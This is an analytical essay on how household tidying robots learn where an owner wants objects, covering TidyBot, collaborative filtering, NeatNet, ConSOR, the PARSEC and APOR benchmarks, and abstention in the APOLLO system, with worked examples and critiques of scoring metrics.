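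When the robot reaches the jigsaw, it takes a close-up, and CLIP compares the picture with its two labels. Suppose the similarity is 0.17 for light-coloured clothing and 0.19 for dark-coloured clothing (both numbers are invented). Both matches are poor, but the robot uses only the ranking, so it treats the jigsaw as dark clothing, which belongs in the closet.

At this stage the language model receives only the category, "dark-coloured clothing", with no mention of the half-finished jigsaw in the room. If the jigsaw were mentioned, the model might well predict that people would dislike having it cleared away.

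The robot then reaches down and closes its gripper at the centre of what it detected. If it picks up only one piece, it drops that piece in the closet. The next overhead photograph shows the rest of the jigsaw still on the floor, so the robot goes back. At 15 to 20 seconds a trip, moving 300 pieces one at a time would take 75 to 100 minutes.

The pieces might also be too small and flat to grasp. According to the code release from Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), the robot is reliable with Lego Duplo blocks 32 millimetres across, which are much easier to grip. If the robot failed to grasp a piece, it would keep trying, because the published loop has no step for giving up on an object.

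A designer could tell the robot to skip any object that matches every label poorly. The robot would then leave the jigsaw alone, but it would also leave the mug, which the owner wants moved. And if she later added a rule about toys, the jigsaw would match "toy" quite well and the robot would put it away. A poor match only shows that the rules don't cover an object, not whether she wants it left alone.

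### Adding "leave it" to the list

The owner could try to solve this with more examples. Suppose the list of receptacles includes "leave it" along with the drawer and the closet, and she gives two examples for it, a half-finished jigsaw and a half-built Lego castle. The benchmark also provides two examples for each receptacle. The model might then add "leave unfinished projects where they are" to its summary, which would also cover a half-sewn dress she never mentioned.

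This would probably work some of the time, but other rules fit the same two examples. "Leave toys and games" would leave every loose block on the floor, and "leave jigsaws and Lego castles" wouldn't protect the dress. Newer models may lean towards the broader kind of rule. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that newer models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralized more often than older ones. But it studied summaries of research papers, and a tidying rule is supposed to generalize, so the result is only suggestive.

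Even if the rule were right, CLIP would still have to recognise an unfinished project in a photograph. That label describes an object's state more than its kind, and Wu and colleagues found that CLIP often fails to treat a phrase as a whole. The label "unfinished jigsaw" might match a finished jigsaw just as well, or one that somebody has knocked off a table. The owner could add more specific labels, but CLIP made more mistakes when choosing among more labels.

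The loop would also need to change. If the robot leaves the jigsaw alone, the jigsaw is still the nearest object on the floor, so the robot will return to it after the next photograph unless it remembers which objects it has decided to leave. A designer might make "leave" a third action alongside placing and tossing, but the robot would have to check for it earlier, because in the published loop it picks the object up before it carries out the chosen action.

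Collin and Ayub ran the closest test of the idea so far, and the result is discouraging. They took a system that summarizes a user's habits into rules and gave it the option of leaving objects unplaced. It used that option for only 22% of the objects that should have stayed unplaced.

Other systems decide what to do with an object without relying on the user's examples. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) starts with the example of a desk with an elaborate Lego sports car on it, which a robot should not take apart and put away. The paper's robot gathers more information before it acts. GPT-4 receives a list of the objects on the desk and writes a question about each, such as whether the car is made of Lego. The robot takes a close-up from a useful angle, and a model that can read images answers the question. After up to five rounds, GPT-4 chooses among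 five ways to handle the object, which can include leaving it as it is.

On 308 objects from 70 real surfaces, this method beat a version that asked no questions by an average of 27.7%. The close-ups themselves added about 6%, which was not statistically significant. A robot like this could ask whether some of the jigsaw's pieces were already joined and, if so, GPT-4 would have a reason to leave the puzzle alone.

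However, five annotators chose the right answers in this test by vote, and they agreed with each other only 67% of the time on average. Common sense might protect the jigsaw, but it would be less help with the teapot. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot should sometimes ask the owner.

The scene-graph system that scored 91.4% on TidyBot's benchmark also checks whether an object needs moving. GPT-4V rates each object's current position from 0 to 100, and the system treats objects that score 50 or below as misplaced. In a test on larger simulated houses, 90.8% of the objects it flagged were misplaced.

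This is less safe than it sounds, because most of the objects in the test were misplaced to begin with. Going by the published scores, about 818 of every 1,000 objects were misplaced and 182 were fine. The system flagged about 720 of the misplaced objects and 73 of the others, which is roughly 40% of the objects it should have left alone.

TidyBot moves anything it finds on the floor, but a designer can also reverse this default. The agent in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* works under a rule not to touch anything whose state is uncertain.

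### A rule that the owner can read

Much of this criticism concerns things that Wu and colleagues never meant TidyBot to do. They define the task as clearing everything off the floor, so anyone who starts the robot has already decided that nothing on the floor should stay there. People make a similar decision when they pick up cables before running a robot vacuum. In the example room, this limit protects the cushion, the teapot and the scarf, which are not on the floor, but it also means that the robot ignores the remote control on the windowsill and the paperback on the radiator. The owner could protect the jigsaw by moving it to a table before she starts the robot, but she would have to remember to do so.

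TidyBot's rules are also easy to read. Wu and colleagues show all the receptacle rules for one of the real scenes: tools go on the right shelf, wooden blocks on the middle shelf and fruit on the left shelf. An owner who disagrees can edit a line of text, whereas correcting how TIDEE's detector classified a clock took thousands of rounds of extra training. The model scored 97.5% when given human-written summaries, which suggests that such edits would work.

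Reading the rules is less likely to reveal what they leave out. The owner might approve two sensible lines about clothes without thinking of the jigsaw. She would be more likely to catch the mistake if she watched the robot work. In its default mode, the released software waits for someone to press Enter before every command, and pressing Escape stops the robot at any time. But approving each command at a keyboard might take her longer than tidying up herself.

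Written rules also work best for people whose habits can be described in a sentence or two, and many people's habits can't be. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, found that real users' arrangements were looser and more varied than rule-based ones. A version of TidyBot's method using GPT-4 placed only 44% of objects where those users had put them.

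## Learning one person's habits from past and half-finished arrangements

The owner of the example living room shouldn't have to tell a robot where her teapot goes, because it is already on the bookshelf. A robot that learned from how she arranges things could pick up habits she has never put into words. Some methods learn from the person's past arrangements, some from the in-scene context, meaning the objects already in place when the robot starts, and a few from both.

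### Borrowing from people with similar shelves

Online shops recommend products by finding patterns in many customers' ratings, a technique called collaborative filtering. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) applied it to organizing objects on shelves and in boxes.

Their method starts with a large table that has a row for every pair of objects and a column for every person. An entry is 1 if the person keeps the two objects in the same container and 0 if she keeps them apart. Most entries are blank. To start a new owner's column, the robot looks at what already shares a shelf in her home, or asks her about a few pairs. It then estimates each blank entry:

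rating = μ + b_pair + b_user + s · t

Here μ is the average of all known ratings. The pair's bias, b_pair, is high for salt and pepper, which most people keep together, and low for candy and vinegar. The user's bias, b_user, reflects how readily this person groups things. The pair and the person are each described by a short list of numbers, s and t. To account for the person's taste, the method multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results.

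Suppose the owner buys a vase, and the robot has to estimate whether it belongs with her paperbacks. In this invented example, μ is 0.40, the pair's bias is −0.30 because few people keep vases with books, and her own bias is 0.05. These add up to only 0.15. But if, judging by her other shelves, she groups things she likes to look at, s · t might add 0.55, raising the estimate to 0.70.

The estimated ratings for pairs of objects can conflict. Someone may want pasta next to rice and next to tomato sauce, but not rice next to tomato sauce. The last step therefore links every pair of objects, using the pair's rating as the strength of the link. It then splits the objects into groups so that the total strength of the links between groups is as low as possible, and assigns each group a container.

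In one test, 15 people sorted 26 toys into up to six boxes. Given 300 of a person's pair ratings, the method reproduced all of that person's boxes exactly in 80% of cases, compared with 56% to 58% for methods that used the average person's ratings. The 80% is less impressive because 26 toys make only 325 pairs, so the method already had nearly all of the person's ratings. Abdo and colleagues had also enlarged their table of ratings by making 50 partial copies of each participant's, so it probably included copies of the test person's own ratings. With 100 known ratings, the method got all the boxes right 55% of the time.

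A pair rating can record that this owner keeps a teapot with her books, but not that a jigsaw should stay on the floor, because the jigsaw shares a container with no other object.

### A tidying style as a list of numbers

Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, predict exact positions instead of groups. Their system, NeatNet, takes in a scene that the user has arranged, such as a dining table, with the position of each object and an embedding of its name. One part of the network compresses the scene into a short list of numbers, the user vector. Another part has to rebuild every object's position from the user vector and the objects' names. Training minimises

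(error in the rebuilt positions)² + β × (how far the user vectors stray from a standard bell curve)

The second term keeps the vectors from scattering, so people with similar habits end up with nearby vectors. Each vector is too short to hold every object's position, so the network has to use it for traits that affect many objects at once. For the dining table, the vectors of left-handed and right-handed users formed separate clusters.

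Kapelyukh and Johns trained NeatNet on 67 people and tested it on eight others. When they hid one object from a table setting, NeatNet predicted its position with an average error of 2.6 centimetres, compared with 10.4 for the average position across users. The difference was largest for the fork, at 1.2 centimetres against 15.1, probably because left-handed and right-handed users place it on opposite sides and the average matches neither group. For the plate, the average position was slightly more accurate.

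The eight test users also rated tidied scenes from 0 to 10, giving NeatNet's versions an average of 8.76 and their own original arrangements 8.51. The gap means little with so few people, but Kapelyukh and Johns plausibly suggest that the network uses what it learned from other people to correct careless details. This helps with a crooked fork but could be a problem for the teapot, because the network may also "correct" a deliberate choice that few training users share.

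### Completing a half-filled shelf

*ConSOR* (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023) uses only the current scene, which has some containers that already hold a few objects and a table with the objects still to put away. A neural network gives each object an embedding that depends on its category, its current container and everything else in the scene. Training moves the embeddings of two objects closer together if the objects share a container in the finished arrangement, and farther apart if they don't. The robot then averages the embeddings in each container and puts each remaining object in the container whose average is closest to the object's own embedding.

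The researchers generated scenes from four schemes. One groups objects by class, another by shop category, and a third by how people handle them. The fourth puts one of everything in each container, as when packing lunches, so a second spoon has to go in a container that doesn't have one yet. The researchers never gave the network a label for the scheme a scene followed.

ConSOR got 98% to 100% of arrangements entirely right with familiar objects, and 91% to 100% with ten kinds of object it had not trained on. A version of Abdo and colleagues' method got 89% to 93% on the first three schemes, even though it was given the scheme, and 0% on the fourth, which pair ratings can hardly express. Real people's arrangements are not limited to these four schemes.

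### PARSEC: shelves that real people arranged

For a benchmark called PARSEC, Ramachandruni and Chernova hired people online to arrange objects in a pantry, bathroom cabinet, dresser, fridge or display shelf. They kept the data from 72 people, each of whom arranged six sets of objects in the same piece of furniture, for a total of 432 arrangements covering 93 kinds of object.

Each test starts with one of a person's arrangements, with some or all of the objects removed. A method has to put them back where the person had them. It can use whatever is still on the shelves and the person's other five arrangements.

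Each set of objects mixed relevant items with random household ones, and participants were told to arrange only the relevant ones. They therefore judged what to leave out as well as where to put the rest. PARSEC doesn't test decisions about what to leave out, because it only removes objects that someone had placed.

The participants also varied their own arrangements. In one example, a user has kept peanut butter on several different shelves, but this time wants it beside the bread, with the other sandwich ingredients and snacks. Ramachandruni and Chernova designed a method, ContextSortLM, to cope with this:

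1. A language model writes rules for each past arrangement separately, much as in TidyBot.
2. A second request merges the rules into one structured record, which can list several acceptable places for the same objects.
3. The system writes the current contents of the shelves as Python commands and adds the record. The language model continues the program with a command for each remaining object.

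The second step is new. Simply joining the rules could give two contradictory instructions for the peanut butter, while summarizing the rules in prose tends to make them too general.

The main evaluation tests methods on new types of furniture. Collin and Ayub report that it has 3,507 scenarios, covering all 72 users and 15 environments. Each environment is a single piece of furniture of one of three types: identical shelves in a column, identical shelves in a grid, or furniture with different kinds of surface. ConSOR and collaborative filtering were trained on two types and tested on the third. The other methods used GPT-4 without any training on the dataset. Each method's score is the share of removed objects that it put on the same surface as the user had.

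| Method | Past arrangements | In-scene context | Column | Grid | Mixed surfaces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | All five | Yes | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, non-interactive | All five | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| TidyBot variant | One, at random | No | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | None | Yes | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Collaborative filtering | All five | No | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

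APRICOT normally asks the user questions, but this version could only use past arrangements to write a description of the user's preferences. NeatNet can't work in a new environment, and it scored 0.28 in environments it had trained on. ConSOR scored 0.31, far below its 98% on an earlier test, even though PARSEC gives credit for each object and the earlier test required a perfect arrangement.

Scoring a method on whether it picks the user's exact surface is harsh when several surfaces would do, so Ramachandruni and Chernova asked 108 people to study a user's past arrangements and judge four methods' predictions. On furniture with mixed surfaces, 60.7% of raters said ContextSortLM's arrangement matched the user's preferences perfectly, compared with 7.1% for APRICOT. On identical shelves, APRICOT did slightly better. When the raters ranked the methods, few differences were statistically significant,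 which suggests that people accept a fair amount of variation. But raters objected when a method put unrelated items in a place with a special purpose, such as a fridge's vegetable drawer.

### Why TidyBot's method scored only 0.44

In its own benchmark, TidyBot put 91.2% of unseen objects in the right place. PARSEC is harder for it in several ways.

Real people are less consistent than the scenarios in TidyBot's benchmark, each of which follows a pattern that someone could state in a few lines. When Ramachandruni and Chernova compared arrangements of a fridge, each real user's arrangements resembled one another less than those generated from TidyBot-style rules did.

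The PARSEC variant of TidyBot also had less information than the original. TidyBot's users gave two examples for every receptacle, while the variant received one past arrangement, chosen at random, because TidyBot takes a single set of examples. That arrangement might have included an empty shelf or nothing like the new object. The variant did not take into account what was on the shelves at the time.

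The placements PARSEC counts as correct can be arbitrary. Suppose a user always keeps her mugs together but uses the left shelf one day and the right shelf the next. A rule learned from the first day gets every mug wrong on the second, even though it captures her habit of keeping them together.

The two figures were measured with different users, amounts of information, kinds of right answer and language models, so the drop from 91% to 44% doesn't show how much worse TidyBot would do in a real home.

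ContextSortLM has both more information and a better way of recording it, so both could contribute to the gap between 0.44 and 0.59. APRICOT has the same information as ContextSortLM but condenses it into prose, and it scored 0.53. That suggests that about nine of the 15 points come from the extra information and about six from the structured record.

### Training a planner by rewarding good placements

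A designer can also change the language model itself. In LLM-Personalize, Han and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to plan for a robot in Housekeep's simulated houses. Unlike the PARSEC methods, this planner has to find the misplaced objects itself.

Han and colleagues first train GPT-3.5 to imitate a scripted demonstrator that has the right answers. Each of the demonstrator's plans either explores the house or moves one misplaced object to a correct receptacle. In the next stage, self-training, the model tries 20 practice tasks five times each. Each of its plans scores +1 for a correct placement, −1 for picking up an object that was already in the right place, and 0 otherwise. The researchers then train the model on the plans that scored +1 and repeat the process.

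These are the results on new tasks in the same houses. The score is the net gain from tidying, as in Han and colleagues' tests of existing planners, so a robot that does nothing gets 0.

| House | Before training | After imitation | After two rounds of self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.6% | 17.6% | 29.6% |
| 2 | −9.8% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| 3 | −4.0% | 24.3% | 43.3% |
| 4 | −30.2% | 25.7% | 20.4% |
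| Average | −11.9% | 20.1% | 29.6% |

Training turned the planner from harmful to clearly useful in every house, although most of the mess remained.

The penalty for wrong moves has less effect than one might expect because the model learns only from plans that earned +1. Training discards both a plan that disturbs a well-placed teapot and a plan that moves nothing. The planner indirectly learns to leave well-placed objects alone by copying plans that moved something else.

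Its "user preferences" are also the majority votes that Kant and colleagues collected for Housekeep. This may be why some of the training carried over well to another house. A planner trained in the fourth house scored 42.4% in the third, almost as much as one trained there. Less carried over between the second house and the first (17.0%, compared with 29.6%). An owner who wanted to train the planner on her own habits would have to supply the right answers for 100 practice runs in each round.

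### The reasons people give

None of these methods identifies why a person put something where she did. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2026) proposes four reasons: practicality (it fits the space), habit (often-used things are within reach), semantic fit (related things stay together) and common sense (other people would expect it there).

Sixty-three people arranged a kitchen and a living room on screen, once from scratch and once by improving an existing layout. After each task, they rated their satisfaction and how far they agreed with 12 statements, three for each of the four reasons. The answers fell into four groups that broadly matched those reasons and accounted for 61% of the variation.

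People who scored higher on practicality or semantic fit were more satisfied with their arrangements. An increase of one standard deviation in either score roughly tripled the odds of a higher satisfaction rating, and the same increase in habit multiplied the odds by 1.9. Common sense had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because it overlaps with the other reasons.

People's layouts varied a great deal. Fashae and colleagues measured the overlap between two people's layouts as the number of placements they shared, divided by the number of distinct placements the two made between them. The average was 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. With ten objects, this means two people would agree on about five in the kitchen and between three and four in the living room. A majority vote is therefore a poor way to predict where a particular person will put things, especially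 in the living room.

Fashae and colleagues then turned each reason into a score between 0 and 1 and built a planner that looks for the arrangement with the highest total:

total = w₁ × practicality + w₂ × habit + w₃ × semantic fit + w₄ × common sense

The weights come from one person's questionnaire answers, so a designer can see which reasons most affect where the planner puts things. The planner was compared with four chosen participants, two for each room. It matched 80% and 90% of their placements in the kitchen, and 40% and 60% in the living room. In both living rooms, it put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl, although the participants had put the pillow on the sofa.

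The planner must place every object exactly once, and the participants had to place everything too. One participant explained that many of the items had gone on the coffee table because they didn't belong in a living room. Some participants also mentioned looks or temporary use, which the four reasons don't fully cover. The owner of the example room wants her teapot on the bookshelf for its looks and her jigsaw on the floor for temporary use.

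### When personalizing is worth the trouble

If nearly everyone keeps an object in the same place, learning one person's habits adds little. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, tested this for robots that look for lost things. They asked 200 people where they kept 15 common objects and how fixed each object's place was, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). The average answer for an object is its rigidity, ρ, which determines how far the robot relies on a personal prediction:

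α = (4.3 − ρ) / (4.3 − 3.8), kept between 0 and 1

chance of a room = α × personal prediction + (1 − α) × population's habit

A toothbrush has a rigidity above 4.3, so the robot uses only the population's habit. At a rigidity of 4.05, it would give equal weight to the population's habit and a prediction for the individual resident. A network makes this personal prediction using the resident's scores on a short personality test. Li and colleagues trained the network on simulated households, in which a language model that had learned from the survey answers moved objects around for 14 days.

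In tests on these simulated residents, using the personality scores made room predictions 0.4 percentage points less accurate for the objects that moved least. Predictions became about 2 points more accurate for the middle group and 13.2 points more accurate for the objects that moved most. The combined policy cut search effort by 7.8% compared with using the population's habits alone. Personalizing every time cut it by 7.3%, so most of the benefit came from the personal prediction rather than from deciding when to use it.

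In a blind comparison, participants who had a preference chose the population's habit more often than the personal prediction. They chose the personal prediction 28.4% of the time for the most fixed objects and 36.3% of the time for the least fixed.

A tidying robot could use the same rule, but it would put the teapot in the wrong place. An owner who always keeps her teapot on the bookshelf would call its place fixed, and so would someone who always keeps one in the kitchen. Teapots would then get a high rigidity score, and the robot would put hers where most people keep theirs. Li and colleagues' question measures how settled an object is within each home, not how much homes agree on where it goes. A robot that searches for things also needs to predict where they are, which can be somewhere nobody wants them.

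### Who decides what is already in place?

Most of the tidying methods above assume that objects already in place are where they belong and that every remaining object must be put somewhere. Abdo and colleagues' robot takes any two objects on the same shelf as a sign that the person prefers them together. ConSOR and ContextSortLM use the shelves' contents as a guide and place every remaining object. LLM-Personalize is the exception, because it has to work out which objects are misplaced.

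Under this assumption, a robot can be very good at leaving things alone because whoever wrote its list of objects to tidy has already judged what to leave. If the list contains only the mug, the jumper, the remote control and the paperback, the robot leaves the teapot, the scarf, the cushion and the jigsaw where they are. It may also learn from the teapot that she keeps attractive things among her books.

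Ramachandruni and colleagues acknowledge that the list can be hard to write. New groceries arrive in bags, so a robot can easily tell them from the food already in the pantry, but a living room has no similar cue. If the robot lists everything on the floor, it includes the jigsaw but misses the paperback on the radiator. It then treats the paperback as correctly placed and may infer that this owner keeps books on radiators.

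Ramachandruni and colleagues suggest that systems such as TIDEE and Housekeep could help to write the list of objects to tidy. Those systems might well include the teapot, because most people keep teapots in the kitchen. The robot would then pick up the teapot, work out from the owner's past arrangements that she keeps it on the bookshelf, and put it back. But if the jigsaw was in the cupboard in every past arrangement, the robot couldn't learn from them to leave it out.

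Even a past arrangement with the jigsaw on the floor might not help. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that ContextSortLM is sensitive to stray placements, such as a coffee mug once left in the fridge, and plan to make it ignore them. A method that discards any placement seen only once would discard both the mug in the fridge and the jigsaw on the floor.

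## Learning when an object should not be placed

A planner that must put every object somewhere cannot learn that the owner wants something left out. Collin and Ayub changed this by adding an UNPLACED option to the list of surfaces. A robot deciding where to put a jigsaw can then choose the cupboard, the bookshelf or UNPLACED. If it chooses UNPLACED, it abstains from placing the jigsaw.

Because UNPLACED sits in the list like any shelf, a model can learn it in the same way. Each past arrangement shows which objects the person put on which surface and which she left out, so there is a right answer for both kinds of object. Collin and Ayub compute three scores:

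- Placing accuracy covers the objects that belong on a surface, and counts only the exact surface as correct.
- Abstaining accuracy covers the objects that should stay unplaced.
- Mixed accuracy covers all of them together.

A robot that puts everything away perfectly would score 1 on placing and 0 on abstaining.

### APOR, a benchmark where some things stay out

Because PARSEC can't test abstention, Collin and Ayub used a language model to generate a benchmark called APOR. It has 10 organizing profiles, 30 synthetic users, 5,784 test scenarios and 150 environments, each a whole room with several pieces of furniture. One profile sorts things by kind, another groups things that people use together, and the "Exclusionist" leaves most things out.

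Each user arranges a room six times. As in PARSEC, one arrangement is the target and the other five are the examples. The robot may start with an empty room, a room missing a single object, or one with 5, 10 or 15 objects already in the right place. Some scenarios move one, two or three of those objects to wrong surfaces, to imitate a room where not everything is where the owner wants it. The robot doesn't have to correct these errors, but they could mislead it about where the other objects go.

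### How APOLLO decides

Collin and Ayub's system, APOLLO, combines a small model with a large language model. They train the small one from scratch for each user in each room. From every past arrangement they make up to eight practice scenes, with up to six objects taken out, so the model learns from at most 40 scenes. It then scores every option for every object on the list:

score(x, s) = E_o(x) · v_s + b_s

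v_s = E_s(s) + c_s + α_s g

Here x is the object and s is a surface or UNPLACED. E_o(x) is the object's embedding, a list of 32 numbers, and v_s is a list of the same length for the surface as it is now. The dot means multiplying the numbers in the same position in each list and adding the results. The bias b_s raises or lowers the score of s by the same amount for every object.

The surface's list, v_s, has three parts. E_s(s) describes the surface itself, and c_s is the average embedding of the objects on it, or zero if it is empty. The last part, g, summarizes the room by averaging over all the surfaces, with a learned embedding standing in for each empty one. The weight α_s = σ(K(s) · g) sets how much that summary counts for this surface. K(s) is another learned list, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1.

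Suppose the jigsaw is on the list, and embeddings have two numbers instead of 32. All the values here are invented. For the cupboard, E_s is (0.5, 0.2), c_s is (0.3, 0.3), g is (0.4, 0.2) and α_s is 0.5, so v_s is (1.0, 0.6). If the jigsaw's embedding is (1.0, 0.5) and the cupboard's bias is −0.1, the score is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2. The model scores the other options in the same way and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

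| Option | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 1.20 | 0.43 |
| UNPLACED | 1.16 | 0.41 |
| Bookshelf | 0.20 | 0.16 |

On its own, the small model would choose the cupboard. APOLLO first checks the margin between the two highest probabilities. On APOR, it accepts the small model's answer if the margin is at least 0.05. Here the margin is only 0.02, so APOLLO queries the language model, using the same prompts as ContextSortLM. If the owner's examples had raised the score for UNPLACED to 1.5, the probability of UNPLACED would be 0.50, against 0.37 for the cupboard, and APOLLO would leave the jigsaw out without querying the language model.

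In a project page on the work, *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement* (2026), Collin also gives an ambiguous scene or a lack of good examples as a reason to abstain. But under the margin rule, when the system is in doubt, it always asks the language model instead of abstaining directly, and the language model is the part of the system that is worse at abstaining. A more cautious rule would leave the jigsaw out when the cupboard and UNPLACED are nearly tied.

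### Placing and abstaining pull apart

| System | Placing | Abstaining | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Small model alone | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| APOLLO | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The language model is better at placing objects, while the small model is much better at leaving them out. APOLLO falls between them on both and has the best mixed score by 0.01. APOLLO beats the language model on the mixed score for all ten profiles, but the small model's advantage over the language model is uneven. The small model scores 0.77 on the Exclusionist profile to the language model's 0.26, which accounts for about 40% of its average lead.

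The language model here is Llama 3.3 70B, which is weak by current standards. The prompt may matter too. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), the best of six models abstained from only 39.0% of unclear or impossible instructions, but two models rose from below 20% to around 90% when the prompt presented abstention as an option.

Collin and Ayub also divided the rooms into thirds by the complexity of their layout. Each cell below gives placing accuracy, then abstaining accuracy:

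| System | Simplest rooms | Middle third | Most complex rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.16 |
| Small model alone | 0.18 / 0.62 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.57 |
| APOLLO | 0.27 / 0.51 | 0.24 / 0.52 | 0.24 / 0.38 |

Every task is harder in complex rooms, but APOLLO's abstaining accuracy drops most, from 0.52 in the middle third of rooms by complexity to 0.38 in the most complex third. Its mixed score there is 0.33, slightly below the small model's 0.34, so asking the language model no longer improves the score.

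Putting two of ten objects on the wrong surfaces lowered mixed accuracy by only 0.014 for the language model, 0.005 for APOLLO and 0.001 for the small model. Collin and Ayub take the small model's result as a sign that it is robust. The result could also mean that the model gets most of its score without making much use of what is on the shelves.

On PARSEC, where every object belongs on some surface, APOLLO placed 61% of objects correctly, compared with 59% for both the small model and ContextSortLM with GPT-4. Some of this small gain may come from how Collin and Ayub chose the threshold. They tried a range of thresholds on stored predictions from both models and chose 0.15 for PARSEC and 0.05 for APOR. A threshold of zero uses the small model alone, so if they then scored these same predictions, the best threshold could not have done worse than the small model.

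The case for the small model is stronger on speed and hardware. On APOR, the language model needs about 20 seconds per scene on two data-centre GPUs, while the small model takes less than a thousandth of a second on a laptop processor. APOLLO sends 57% of the objects in APOR to the language model and takes an estimated 11.6 seconds per scene. On PARSEC, it sends only 23% of the objects.

### A robot that never puts anything away

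A robot that answers UNPLACED for every object scores 0 on placing and 1 on abstaining, and its mixed score is the share of objects that should stay unplaced. The published shares for the ten profiles average about 0.30. The language model's mixed score is 0.25, so by this measure it does worse than a robot that places nothing.

A comparison with a trivial method is easy to leave out. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) argues that accuracy at predicting individual people can't be interpreted without one. In its tests on survey answers, no language model beat the strongest simple predictor.

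The small model and APOLLO seem safely above 0.30, but the true bar may be higher. If a share q of the scored objects should stay unplaced, then

mixed = (1 − q) × placing + q × abstaining

For the small model, 0.38 = (1 − q) × 0.17 + q × 0.56, so q is about 0.54. The language model's scores give 0.63 and APOLLO's give 0.64. The starting scenes could explain why these values are so far above 0.30. If a room has 30 objects, nine of which should stay unplaced, and 15 others are already on their shelves when the robot starts, its list has six objects to place and nine to leave out. The share to leave out rises from 30% to 60%, and at that share a robot that always abstained would score higher than all three systems.

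That conclusion is uncertain because Collin and Ayub average over scenes and then over profiles, so the formula may not hold exactly for the published averages. The small model's abstaining accuracy is above 0.56 in every third of the rooms but averages 0.56 over the profiles, so the averaging has some effect. Anyone with the released code could settle this by running the do-nothing robot on the same scenarios.

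Mixed accuracy also gives a robot the same credit for leaving the jigsaw out as for putting the mug away. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a test of whether language models follow stated scoring rules, uses a score that fixes the do-nothing policy at zero. As *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) defines it, for n answers:

U = (correct − t/(1 − t) × wrong) / n

An abstention adds nothing to the score, and t sets the penalty for a wrong answer. A wrong answer cancels one right answer at t = 0.5 and three at t = 0.75.

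Applied to tidying, a correct answer is an object on the right surface. Suppose there are 100 objects and 30 should stay unplaced. The published accuracies then give roughly these counts:

| System | Put in the right place | Correctly left out | Put away but should have stayed out | Wrong surface, or left out by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21 | 7 | 23 | 49 |
| Small model alone | 12 | 17 | 13 | 58 |
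| APOLLO | 18 | 14 | 16 | 52 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The last column combines two kinds of mistake because the published scores don't separate them. Even if every object in that column was harmlessly left out, the language model would have 21 right placements and 23 wrong ones, and the small model would have 12 right and 13 wrong. APOLLO would have slightly more right than wrong, 18 to 16. So even in this best case, none of the three does much better than the do-nothing robot at t = 0.5, and all of them do worse at t = 0.75.

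The table also shows that when APOLLO consults the language model, it puts about six more objects in the right place than the small model does, but also puts away about three more that should have stayed out. An owner would want that trade if the objects were cushions, but probably not if the robot put away her jigsaw.

### A person's norm or a base rate

The small model's score of 0.56 on abstaining is the most encouraging result in the study because it suggests that a robot can learn what to leave out from five examples. But the model could have reached that score either by learning which objects this person leaves out, which would be part of her restoration norm, or by learning only how often she leaves things out, which is a base rate.

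A robot could match the small model's published scores using the base rate alone. If it leaves a random 56% of objects unplaced, it will leave 56% of the objects that should stay unplaced, so its abstaining accuracy is 0.56. If it then puts 39% of the remaining objects on the right surface, its placing accuracy is 0.44 × 0.39 ≈ 0.17. In the example room, this robot would be as likely to leave the mug on the floor as the jigsaw.

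The small model can easily store such a rate because UNPLACED has its own bias, b_s, which applies to every object. The model may also abstain too readily, leaving objects UNPLACED that belong on a shelf. Its placing accuracy falls from 0.59 on PARSEC to 0.17 on APOR, while the language-model method falls only from 0.59 to 0.30, even though that method also had to switch from GPT-4 to Llama. APOR's rooms have more surfaces to confuse, which must account for some of the drop.

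However, the model has a separate embedding for each object, so it could learn that a particular owner puts her books away but leaves her knitting out. A person's base rate is also useful, because a majority vote would not capture the fact that an Exclusionist leaves most things out.

The missing figure is how often the model abstains on objects that should be placed. A rate of 56% would mean it has learned only how often to abstain, while 10% would mean it has learned a good deal about which objects to leave. Benchmarks for question answering already measure this. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports precision, the share of abstentions that were correct, and the share of cases requiring abstention in which the model abstained. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) counts false and appropriate abstentions separately, and cautions that a higher abstention rate isn't necessarily better.

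### Owners that a language model invented

Even a model that learned each user's norm perfectly would have learned it from invented users, because APOR's preferences were never validated by humans. The number of abstentions is also partly a design choice, since Collin and Ayub removed 60% of the original ones at random. If the remaining abstentions make up 30% of all objects, the language model had originally left slightly more than half of the objects unplaced. A small model that learns APOR's base rate therefore learns a rate that the researchers adjusted, and nobody knows the rate in real homes.

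Synthetic users may also be too predictable. In the survey study, Chen and colleagues found that language models exaggerate how strongly a person's group predicts their answers. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but it explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. The researchers prompted the models with demographic details, not organizing profiles, but an invented Exclusionist could easily be more consistent than any real person who likes clear surfaces.

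Collin and Ayub call their results a proof of concept and write that APOR does not replace tests with real users or deployed robots. They plan studies with human participants and want to extend the system to homes with several people and to preferences that change over time. On the project page, Collin adds that building APOR showed how strongly a benchmark's design determines which behaviour researchers can test.

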